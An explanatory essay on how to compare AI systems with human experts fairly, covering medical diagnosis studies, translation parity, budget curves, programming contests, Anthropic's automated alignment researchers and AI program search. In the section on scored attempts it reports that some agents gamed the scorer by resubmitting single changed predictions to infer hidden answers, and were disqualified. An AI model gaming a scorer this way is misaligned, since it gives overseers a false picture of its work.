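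Another study has already used records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians did in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Both sides worked from written records, so they had the same information, but the physicians couldn't see the patients. The gap is much smaller than in Microsoft's study, but the cases, the model and the standard for a correct answer all differed, so comparing the two gaps can't show which doctors were better.

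### The dispute over AI and doctors

On August 17, 2026, *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler. They argue that for cognitive medical work, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, even those who use AI. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, reports their claim that AI already surpasses doctors at five fundamental tasks, including drawing out relevant information from patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease.

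The article argues against keeping doctors involved in tasks that AI alone does better than a doctor alone, because a doctor who overrules the AI will more often replace a right answer than a wrong one. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes its conclusion that "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care". This doesn't follow from average scores alone, because an AI might be better overall and still make some mistakes that doctors reliably catch. A doctor who intervened only on those would improve the result.

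John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies behind the article were simulations and that others contradicted it. He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks (EMARKETER, *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*). The AMA insists in its own framework for AI that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Both sides have interests at stake, since Khosla is an investor and the AMA represents physicians.

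One of Whyte's examples was a study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers gave about 1,300 people written medical scenarios and had some of them consult a chatbot. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. The models had the same medical knowledge in both conditions, but the information reached them differently.

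Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in a guest piece in the physician Robert Wachter's newsletter (Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*). They point out that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms. A participant who read that a patient had the worst headache of their life might tell the chatbot only about a "bad headache", whereas the actual patient would probably have said how bad it was. The objection is fair, though real patients also leave out important facts. The Oxford study is stronger evidence about chatbots that wait for users to supply the facts than about systems built to ask for them.

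Google's AMIE is a system of that second kind. Expert physicians reviewed typed consultations that AMIE and other physicians held with actors playing patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler report that the reviewers gave favourable ratings for drawing out the main complaint to 97% of AMIE's consultations and 50% of the physicians'. AMIE also did better at asking about family history, by 50% to 21%. But doctors seldom take a patient's history by typing, so part of the gap may be due to the format rather than a lack of skill. Having the doctors speak to the actors would help to show how much.

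Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely more on a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient through a structured online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician then saw the patient. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians', even though the physicians had access to the AI's. The study addresses Whyte's complaint about simulations better than AMIE does. It is weaker evidence that doctors make good AI advice worse, because Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the physicians had looked at the recommendations.

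The evidence supports the *JAMA* article's claims about separate tasks better than its claim about care as a whole. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases his caution on medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which has traditionally assessed structure, process and outcomes. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, but patients may still fare badly if nobody arranges the treatment or they don't follow it.

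In October, the AMA and five specialty societies rejected claims that AI is better informed than doctors, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Microsoft's results give some support to the claim that AI is better informed. But that claim is narrower than saying AI provides better care, because a system could know more medicine than any generalist and still be the wrong choice to run a clinic.

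### Human parity in translation

A similar dispute arose in machine translation in 2018, when Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Their system met this definition when bilingual raters scored sentences one at a time.

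Careful scoring is especially important under a definition of this kind, because careless raters add noise that can hide a real difference. That noise makes it harder to show that AI outperforms people but easier to claim parity, which requires only that no difference is visible.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same system's output with human translations. When the raters judged how accurately single sentences conveyed the Chinese, they preferred the machine's version in about 50% of comparisons and the human's in 41%, not a significant difference. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the human's version in 52% and the machine's in 37%. On fluency, they preferred the human translations for both single sentences and whole documents.

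Some translation errors can't be seen in a single sentence. A system may translate a company's name one way in the first sentence and another way in the third, or choose "he" for a woman whom the article introduced earlier. Human translators avoid such errors by reading the article, but raters who see only isolated sentences can't reward them for it.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a mismatch in the problem as well. Around half of the test's "Chinese" sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so these sentences were easier for the machine. On sentences originally written in Chinese, human translations were better. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human and machine translations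 apart. The re-evaluation found faults in the human translations too, so the original test had not compared the machine with the best that people could produce.

These findings overturned the claim about the 2018 system, but they are not evidence that people still translate better than AI. General-purpose language models have since replaced systems of that kind at the top of the field. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in most language pairs at WMT, the main annual machine translation competition. The organisers nonetheless subtitled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and in 2025 they called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. Leading models have improved since then. A test on ordinary news in major languages is now unlikely to find a human advantage unless it uses whole documents and professional raters. Tests are still more likely to find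 one in harder texts and in languages with little written material.

### When identical conditions are the wrong aim

Making conditions identical can remove what makes one side better. In 2019 Google DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II against professionals. An early version, which could take in all the visible parts of the map at once, won all ten of its games. DeepMind then made a version that had to move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost its exhibition match. A later version, with a camera-like view and limits on how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8% of active players.

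Limiting an AI's speed helps test whether it has better strategy, since superhuman speed can win games without it. But the results don't predict who would win a real contest in which nobody enforces the limit. The same is true of limits on running thousands of copies or recalling a whole library. If a hospital's AI will have these advantages at work, a test without them won't show how well it will perform there.

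A useful rule is to keep an advantage that a competitor will have in practice and remove one that exists only because of the test. Knowing the medical literature will help an AI with its next patient, but remembering the published answer to a test case will not. For the same reason, doctors should be allowed to use their textbooks but not to look up the case. The 2025 ban prevented them from doing either.

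Different designs are therefore right for different questions:

| Design | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides work without outside sources | Who diagnoses better from what they already know? | MAI-DxO against doctors in 2025 |
| People use their normal reference works | Does the AI beat a lone generalist who can look things up? | MAI-DxO against doctors in 2026 |
| The AI works under human limits of speed or perception | Does the AI still win without those advantages? | AlphaStar's later versions |
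| Each side works with everything it would have in practice | Which should a hospital use for this work? | A trial with real patients and normal hospital staff |
| Each side gets the best tools and organisation available to it | Can the AI beat the best that people can do? | A specialist team with colleagues, references and time, against the AI at full strength |

Only the last design in the table bears directly on the claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build, and even that design would test a team at diagnosing patients rather than at building something. A test of building would also let the specialists and engineers write their own diagnostic software, then compare it with MAI-DxO on new cases. The doctors in Microsoft's study had no chance to do this in either version.

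## Counting the effort on each side

If specialists and engineers tried to write better diagnostic software than MAI-DxO, their result would depend heavily on how much time and money they had and how often they could test a draft. The same is true of an AI's result, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much time, money and testing each side used.

### The currencies of effort

Elapsed time is the time between start and finish. Labour hours are the sum of each person's working time, so three people who spend two hours on a problem together use two hours of elapsed time and six hours of labour. Agents running in parallel can be counted the same way. Money covers wages, model fees and hired computers. Computing is the processor time that models and their experiments use. A scored attempt is a submission that receives a score, which the competitor can use to decide what to try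 next. People may also have spent months preparing tools, data and scorers before the start.

The human work done before an AI starts a task is the easiest to overlook. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in making a web service run faster, and in 2026 an agent that worked for eight hours without human help got the highest score. The blogger laiso (2026) stresses in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* that the engineer behind the agent had spent more than three months refining its scaffold, partly by testing it on past contest problems. A record of contest day alone would show eight hours of machine work and almost no human work. People can also help an AI in advance by choosing which kinds of solution it searches through.

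Contest rules can give both sides equal amounts of some resources. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes an AI system that attempted the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, while the contest was under way. It had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, and the best contestant scored 498.27.

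Few comparisons match this much, but equal numbers of submissions don't guarantee equal numbers of attempts, because a system can write and test many programs privately and submit only the best. On the 2025 problems, a procedure that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined solutions raised a smaller model's score from 291 to 468. The gold medal threshold was 438.3, so the model reached gold only with the extra computing.

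A side may also leave part of its budget unspent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which agents had to manage their model fees, computing and time. Both projects used less than half their budget for model fees. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. On another benchmark, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. An evaluator who reports only an agent's budget may therefore overstate its effort and miss the small amount of human labour that kept it going.

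### Budget curves

A budget curve shows the best score a side reaches for each amount it spends. In a July 2026 note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) describes each agent and person by a function *s*(*x*), where *x* is expenditure and *s* is the score. The curve also shows how much a side must spend to reach a given score. It never falls if the side can keep its best result so far. Most curves climb quickly at first and then flatten, because the easy improvements come early.

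Suppose an AI beats a human team when both spend $1,000. An AI that spends more will also beat a team that spends less, since extra spending never makes either side's results worse. But this doesn't show which side would win if both spent $100 or both spent $100,000. The human team may still be improving at $100,000, long after the AI has stopped. If the team overtakes the AI somewhere between $1,000 and $100,000, either side can truthfully claim to be better by choosing the budget for the comparison.

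*ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, shows that the ranking of two AI agents can depend on how long they have worked. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%, but its estimated cost per task was $7.90, compared with $3.56 for Astra. The figures for shorter times come from recordings of one-hour runs, and an agent that knew it had only ten minutes might have worked differently.

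METR calls the budget at which people and AI reach the same score the "expenditure horizon". AI is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR (2026) illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Very roughly, each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. To find the horizon, an evaluator also has to estimate what agents achieve at each level of total spending. If extra spending hardly changes either side's score, comparing the raw scores is enough.

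*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives some reason to expect agents to do best at small budgets. It argued in April that returns diminish more steeply on spending on agents than on spending on people. On the evidence Cunningham had then, agents could usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If this is right, an AI can beat people at many low-budget tasks and still lose when budgets are large. But a flat curve of performance against spending doesn't always show the limit of what an agent can do, because the agent may have stopped early. New models can also shift the whole curve within months.

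### Research engineering in 2024 and 2026

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, tests people and AI systems on demanding engineering tasks from AI research. It is the best-known case in which the leader changes as both sides get more time. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when each side had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the AI.

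These two ratios also show that the experts gained more from extra time than the AI did. If the experts' two-hour score was *h*, the AI's was 4*h*. The AI's best score after 32 hours must have been at least as high, and the experts scored twice that, so they reached at least 8*h*. Their score therefore rose at least eightfold when their time budget rose sixteenfold. Someone who saw only the two-hour results would have concluded that AI was far ahead of experts in this field, the opposite of what the 32-hour results suggest.

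By 2026 AI was winning with much larger budgets. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts and the AI models worked on AI research problems by designing experiments and interpreting the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran everyone's code. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on one processor or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The experts couldn't use AI to plan or interpret their experiments, but they were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand.

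Jaffe and Sherburn compared budget curves in two directions. The horizontal distance between the curves is their compute multiplier, which is the computing the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above 1, which would mean equal computing.

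The performance multiplier is the vertical distance between the curves, which compares final scores and ignores how quickly each side reached them. AI seems to be improving much faster when measured by the compute multiplier, the horizontal distance. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. Where a curve is nearly flat, a slightly better score can correspond to a much larger compute multiplier, so a model that is "twice as good" by that measure may produce results that are only a little better.

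The two sides had equal computing for experiments, but a run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn note that equal spending might have widened the AI's lead substantially. But they chose easily verified problems with quick feedback, so the results may overstate how good the models are at less tidy research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast progress in METR's own tests. The 2024 result is no longer good evidence that experts overtake AI within a few days on well-defined research problems. Experts might still do so with months to work, but *TasteVal* didn't test that.

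### Short and long programming contests

Programming contests allow a similar comparison with many more people. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs contests on optimisation problems with no known best solution, such as planning delivery routes. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two, and each attracts around 1,000 people. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) turned 40 past contests into a benchmark, *ALE-Bench*, and rated AI systems on the same scale as the human participants, which typically runs from 0 to 3,500.

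OpenAI's o4-mini-high averaged 1,677 on the short contests and 1,307 on the long ones. ALE-Agent, a scaffold the team built for such problems, averaged 2,285 and 1,474 on a smaller set of ten contests. The average person scored about 1,250 in both formats. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that AI does better in short contests because it writes so many programs. A person may have time to explore only a few approaches in four hours, but o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs and ALE-Agent about 1,000. Long contests give people time to work out more sophisticated solutions.

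Imajuku and colleagues stopped these systems after four hours in every contest, even those in which people had worked for a week or more. The lower scores in long contests therefore reflect four hours of AI work against one or two weeks of human work. They don't show that AI would have stopped improving with more time. Extra spending also raised ratings more in short contests. Adding a broad search to ALE-Agent raised its cost from $11 to $100 per problem, and its average rating rose by 837 points in short contests and 395 in long ones.

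Live contests have since tested AI and people under the same time limit. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent finished 21st among 1,000 participants in May 2025. Later that year, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten-hour final of AtCoder's world championship, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

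In December 2025, ALE-Agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people. Its developer, Sakana AI, put the cost at about $1,300 and counted 4,773 calls to two models. The person who wrote the problem was impressed by the solution but thought people still reasoned more accurately, and that the agent's advantage was an overwhelming number of trials. Sakana AI listed tasks lasting several days as a future goal.

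OpenAI reached that goal in 2026. By then the championship's optimisation final lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the AI won by a wide margin. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how uncertain this was. His guess is an informal estimate of the horizontal distance between the two curves.

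The rules controlled scored attempts better than most benchmarks do. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists a five-minute wait between submissions, an overnight pause in submissions and a final ranking based on inputs not used in the provisional one. These rules don't limit how many programs an AI can write between submissions, or stop it from working while its opponents sleep. The contest was also for individuals, so its result doesn't show how the AI would have done against all the finalists working together.

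OpenAI's system also won a second final, on problems with exact solutions. After two hours it had still not solved two of the five problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later, and finished with 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A small scaffold let the system use more computing on a problem, and in this contest, at least, its score was still rising after several hours. The old rule that AI wins short contests and people win long ones no longer holds for programming contests of up to two days.

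### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues claim that their agents "outperform human researchers", based on an AI safety experiment they published in April 2026. The accounts of effort on each side matter more than usual here, and most of the figures are public.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main test, a weak model labelled which reply in each pair of chatbot replies people would prefer, and some of its labels were wrong. A stronger model then learned from those labels, and the aim was for it to do much better than its teacher.

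Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

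The PGRs above are the two sides' actual results, but the percentages are invented. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. One method trained the student on all the weak labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Both models they experimented on were small, so a training run took less than two hours.

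The agents started where the people had stopped. Wen and colleagues gave them the code for the human-tuned methods, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the agents' work as "five further days". The agents could also invent new methods, while the people had worked on existing ones. A person who joined the project in its second week, with that code and the freedom to try anything, might also have improved on 0.23, although probably not by as much.

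The researchers also suggested a different, deliberately vague starting direction to each agent. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas but still reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, compared with more than four times with them. A small amount of human work at the start therefore accounts for a good part of the final score.

### Scored attempts and transfer

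The agents could submit predictions to the scorer as often as they liked. Each score gave them feedback on the same examples that would decide the result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which developers use to tune a system. Some agents trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point and kept the one that scored best.

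Other agents worked out hidden answers by changing their prediction for one example at a time and resubmitting. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries produced by gaming the setup.

As a better check, the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to different data, using them to judge answers to mathematics problems and computer programs. They allowed some retuning of settings but no changes to the methods. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, where the strong model's first guesses, which the method relied on, were much weaker. The top method's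 success in both mathematics and coding is good evidence that the agents had found something real rather than merely fitting the original test.

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the two in the experiment. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said the results had "vanished in production".

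Anthropic's summary says that the trial used the agents' most effective method, which is a little too strong. The technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, and nobody has reported a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. The method used in the trial estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction, and trains on the result. Nobody has published a figure for how the human-tuned methods would have done on Sonnet 4, so the trial can't show which side's methods were better there.

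Wen and colleagues suspect the fault lay in how they applied the method. The method needs the strong model to have clear preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. They did not try letting it reason first, which might have produced a clearer signal. Their explanation is plausible but untested. They also concede that, more generally, the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

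### What the two sides spent

Wen and colleagues give the agents' hours and costs but not the researchers'. If the two researchers worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they spent 2 × 7 × 8 = 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid the people in Anthropic's August study (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026), their labour would have cost $16,800. Both the eight-hour day and the rate are assumptions.

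| Currency | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 further days |
| Labour | 112 hours (assumed) | 800 hours |
| Money | $16,800 in labour (assumed), plus computing | About $18,000, including computing |
| Attempts | Tuning of four earlier methods | Unlimited submissions of any method |
| Starting material | Published research | Published research, the researchers' code and suggested directions |
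| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

On these assumptions, the human labour cost nearly as much as the agents' entire run. The difference in hours was much larger, with the agents working about seven times as long in total. Part of that difference comes from running nine agents at once. Each agent averaged 89 hours and each researcher 56, so an individual agent had only about 1.6 times as long to learn from its own results.

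The cost comparison depends on the assumptions. If the researchers worked only five of the seven days, their labour cost $12,000. If they worked twelve hours every day, it cost $25,200. Their computing would add an unpublished amount to either figure. The $18,000 for the agents also leaves out costs such as the time people spent preparing the data and building the scorer, and the earlier trial runs they used to learn how to set up the agents. If the agents needed the human-tuned code to get started, the cost of the researchers' week should be added to the agents' total, which brings the cost of reaching 0.97 to about $34,800.

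None of these adjustments comes close to reversing the result. Even at twice the cost, an increase from 0.23 to 0.97 is a lot of progress for the money. But the accounts do change how the comparison should be described. Two people spent a week tuning old methods, and nine agents then spent 800 hours looking for new ones, at a broadly similar price.

### Equal cost or full effort

One view is that a fair comparison gives both sides the same amount of money. Employers and funders have limited budgets, and an AI that wins only when it costs a hundred times as much is of little use to most of them. The philosopher Toby Ord compares such results to Formula 1 racing, "showing what is possible, but not what is practical". On this view the April experiment was reasonably fair, because the two sides' total costs were similar. The agents had more hours because an agent cost $22.50 an hour and a person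 cost $150, so the same sum paid for nearly seven times as many agent hours.

The other view is that equal cost is too strict a rule, because cheap parallel work is one of AI's main advantages. Wen and colleagues point out that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. A company that can afford this has no reason to hold its agents to the budget of two people. Anthropic suggests that enough experiments might even make up for weaker judgement about which ideas are promising. One reason for caution is that the agents tend to converge on the same few ideas, and a thousand agents that all try the same thing achieve little more than one.

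Comparisons at equal cost and comparisons with no limit on AI spending support different claims. A win at equal cost shows that AI is the better purchase at that price, which is what a funder choosing between a research team and a set of agents needs to know. It doesn't show who would win with ten times the money. If the AI has no spending limit and the team has a fixed budget, a win shows that AI can reach results that this team did not. That matters to anyone forecasting what AI will discover, but the cost may be too high for ordinary use.

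The claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build requires more than either of these, because it also lets the people put in as much effort as they like. The evidence would have to compare the AI with the best result people could reach. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues plotted the agents' progress hour by hour, but they gave only one point for the human researchers, at the end of one week. Nobody can tell from one point whether the researchers had run out of ideas or were still improving.

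Measuring a human curve would not be expensive. Ten researchers working full-time for two weeks would match the agents' 800 hours and, at $150 an hour, would cost $120,000 before computing. They could start from the same code as the agents, try any method they liked and record their best score every day. If they levelled off at 0.4, the agents' win would look much more impressive than it does now. If they reached 0.8 and were still improving, the original gap would have come mostly from stopping the people after a week.

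## Choosing the strongest human-built system as the rival

In Anthropic's April experiment, two researchers spent a week tuning the methods that the agents later had to beat. Many human-built rivals get no such attention, and the choice of rival can change a result greatly. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from large AI models that contain many small networks on different processors. A balancing program assigns the networks to processors so that no processor is overloaded. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a balancing program that takes 693 milliseconds. An unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory takes 19.5 milliseconds. An AI search produced one that spreads the load equally well in 1.51 milliseconds.

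The AI's program is therefore about 460 times as fast as DeepSeek's and 13 times as fast as the unpublished one. Both figures are correct, but much of the larger one comes from a slow loop in DeepSeek's code that engineers elsewhere had already removed. Someone who knew only the published program would have credited the AI with a speedup that people had mostly achieved already.

To support the claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build, evaluators have to compare AI with the strongest rival they can find or make.

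### Tuned baselines and ablations

A tuned baseline is a rival system adjusted to the task about as carefully as the new system. Tuning may mean choosing better settings, rewriting a slow routine or allowing more attempts. Researchers work on their own system until it performs well but have less reason to do the same for its rival, and an untuned baseline tends to make the new system look better than it is.

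The two leading agents on *Accelerate Bench*, both running Claude models, each made at least 22 of the 32 scientific programs at least twice as fast. This helps people who use those programs. But the original developers may have cared mainly about correct results, and the speed-up doesn't show how much faster a performance engineer could have made the programs.

A single benchmark can also mix strong and weak rivals. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tests models on mathematical constructions. In one set of 45 problems, it compares answers with the best published result on 15 and with a baseline construction on the other 30. GPT-6 Astra, at high effort, averaged 1.00 relative to the baseline constructions but 0.74 relative to the published results. Its overall score of 91 out of 100 does not show this difference. The choice of rival may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups contain different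 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same on both.

Researchers use an ablation to find out which part of a system is responsible for its performance. They remove or replace one part, run the system again and measure the change. Microsoft did this when it tested o3 without the simulated panel of doctors. Without an ablation, a team that combines a good model, an elaborate search and an expert's advice can easily credit the wrong part for the result.

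### What people have published and what they could reach

A published record shows where people stopped. They may have been unable to go further, but they may also have run out of money, finished the paper or moved on to another problem.

*FrontierCS 2* compares AI agents with a fairly strong human-built rival, the code behind a paper's main contribution, run on the paper's own test cases. The benchmark's creators delete that code and give an agent five hours, without internet access, to write something better (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Authors usually tune their method for those test cases, so the deleted code is harder to beat than a program nobody had tried to speed up. But the agents had some help that the authors lacked: a well-defined gap to fill in a working program,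 and a score for each change they submitted during the run.

The outcome also depends on how far an AI must exceed the record. In *NatureBench*, agents have four hours for each of 90 scientific machine-learning tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. The most successful agent matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks. When only improvements of more than 10% counted, the highest success rate was 17.8%.

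Average gains can hide large differences between problems. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved on reproduced versions of existing methods by an average of 10.4% across 20 benchmarks. Two benchmarks, with gains of 64.4% and 46.4%, accounted for more than half of the total, and the other 18 averaged about 5.4%. A very large gain on one benchmark may mean the agent had an unusually good idea, or that few people had worked hard on that benchmark.

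The best way to find out whether people could do better is to have them try again. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) comes close to this. TIS-100 is a game where players write tiny programs for simple processors, and for a decade they have competed on a public leaderboard to make those programs faster and smaller. A faster program may need more instructions, so each puzzle has a range of best trade-offs between speed and size instead of a single record.

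Sixteen language models, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle and no access to the leaderboard, found 133 new points on these frontiers, which enthusiasts had worked on for ten years. The new points covered 18 of the 55 puzzles and included three outright speed records. Within days, players took up the models' programs and improved on most of them. The old records had understated what the players could do, although the players showed this only after seeing the AI's ideas.

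### How AI-driven program search works

Many reports of AI beating expert designs come from program search, in which a language model writes large numbers of programs and a computer tests them. A person first writes a scorer and usually provides a starting program. The model reads the problem and some earlier programs, then proposes a new or edited one. The scorer runs the proposal, and the system stores it with its score. The system then chooses a few stored programs to show the model in the next round. Most systems choose mainly high-scoring programs, plus some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or a person stops it. Researchers often call this code evolution and the chosen programs parents.

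*Organon* (2026) describes one such search on a problem from an AtCoder contest. The starting program scored 3.67 million points. None of the first five candidates beat it, and four scored at most 0.89 million, two of them almost complete rewrites. The agent running the search then required smaller edits that kept the parent's working structure, and two of the next six candidates set new records. The agent also built its own copy of the scorer, which took about eight seconds, and used it to tell the model which cases the parent program handled worst.

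The best score rose in nine steps to 8.88 million, or 2.42 times the starting score. Only 38 of the 100 candidates improved on their parents, so a search like this depends on a scorer that can reject bad programs quickly and with little compute. The 2.42 ratio compares the final program only with the starting one, so it isn't evidence of how the final program would have ranked among the contest's human entrants.

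Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Google also used it to improve how work is scheduled in its data centres, and said the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

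AlphaEvolve also improved on the best existing human results for a range of mathematical problems. One was the kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. Some improvements were very small, such as lowering the bound in Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

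### Expert designs in systems research

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley applied program search to ten problems in computer system performance. They used three open-source search systems and limited each run to 100 rounds. Each search took at most eight hours and cost no more than $30. These costs exclude the time the researchers spent writing prompts and scorers, which they estimated at a few hours to a few days per problem.

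For most problems, Cheng and colleagues took the human-built rival from a recent research paper, and they often used that paper's simulator as the scorer. Some versions of the problems had no published solution, so they adapted an existing one or used a method from a related setting. The table gives the figures from their detailed case studies, which sometimes differ from those in their own paper's summaries.

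| Problem | Human-built rival | Result of the AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Using cheap, unreliable cloud servers in one region | Uniform Progress, from a prize-winning 2024 paper | Savings 6% higher on average, and up to 35% higher on single recordings |
| The same problem across several regions | The researchers' own extension of Uniform Progress | 17% cheaper |
| Balancing load between processors | An AI laboratory's unpublished program | 13 times as fast, with equal balance |
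| Reordering tables so that a language model can reuse earlier work | A published algorithm | Three times as fast, with similar reuse |
| Ordering database transactions as they arrive | Shortest Makespan First, published in 2024 | Equal |
| Ordering a batch of transactions in advance | Shortest Makespan First again | Total running time 60% lower |
| Moving data between clouds | A published method | No improvement |

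The strongest comparison is with Uniform Progress, a recent design that experts tuned for renting cloud servers under a deadline. Cloud companies sell spare servers at a discount of 60% to 90% but can take them back at any moment, so the customer has to decide when to pay full price. Uniform Progress uses every discounted server available, even one that will soon disappear. The AI's policy tracks how long these servers have been lasting and sometimes waits for a more stable one. It beat Uniform Progress on the experts' own simulator.

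The win also depended on which search system the researchers used. They tried three systems with two models each, and four of the six combinations did worse on average than Uniform Progress. The 6% gain comes from the best combination.

The 60% reduction for batches of transactions is less impressive than it looks, because Shortest Makespan First has to work quickly and without full information about what each transaction will do, while the AI's algorithm could take longer and compare every pair of transactions first. Cheng and colleagues know of no earlier published solution for batches, so the AI had no specialised rival. Under the original rules, the search only rediscovered Shortest Makespan First, which the model had probably seen in training.

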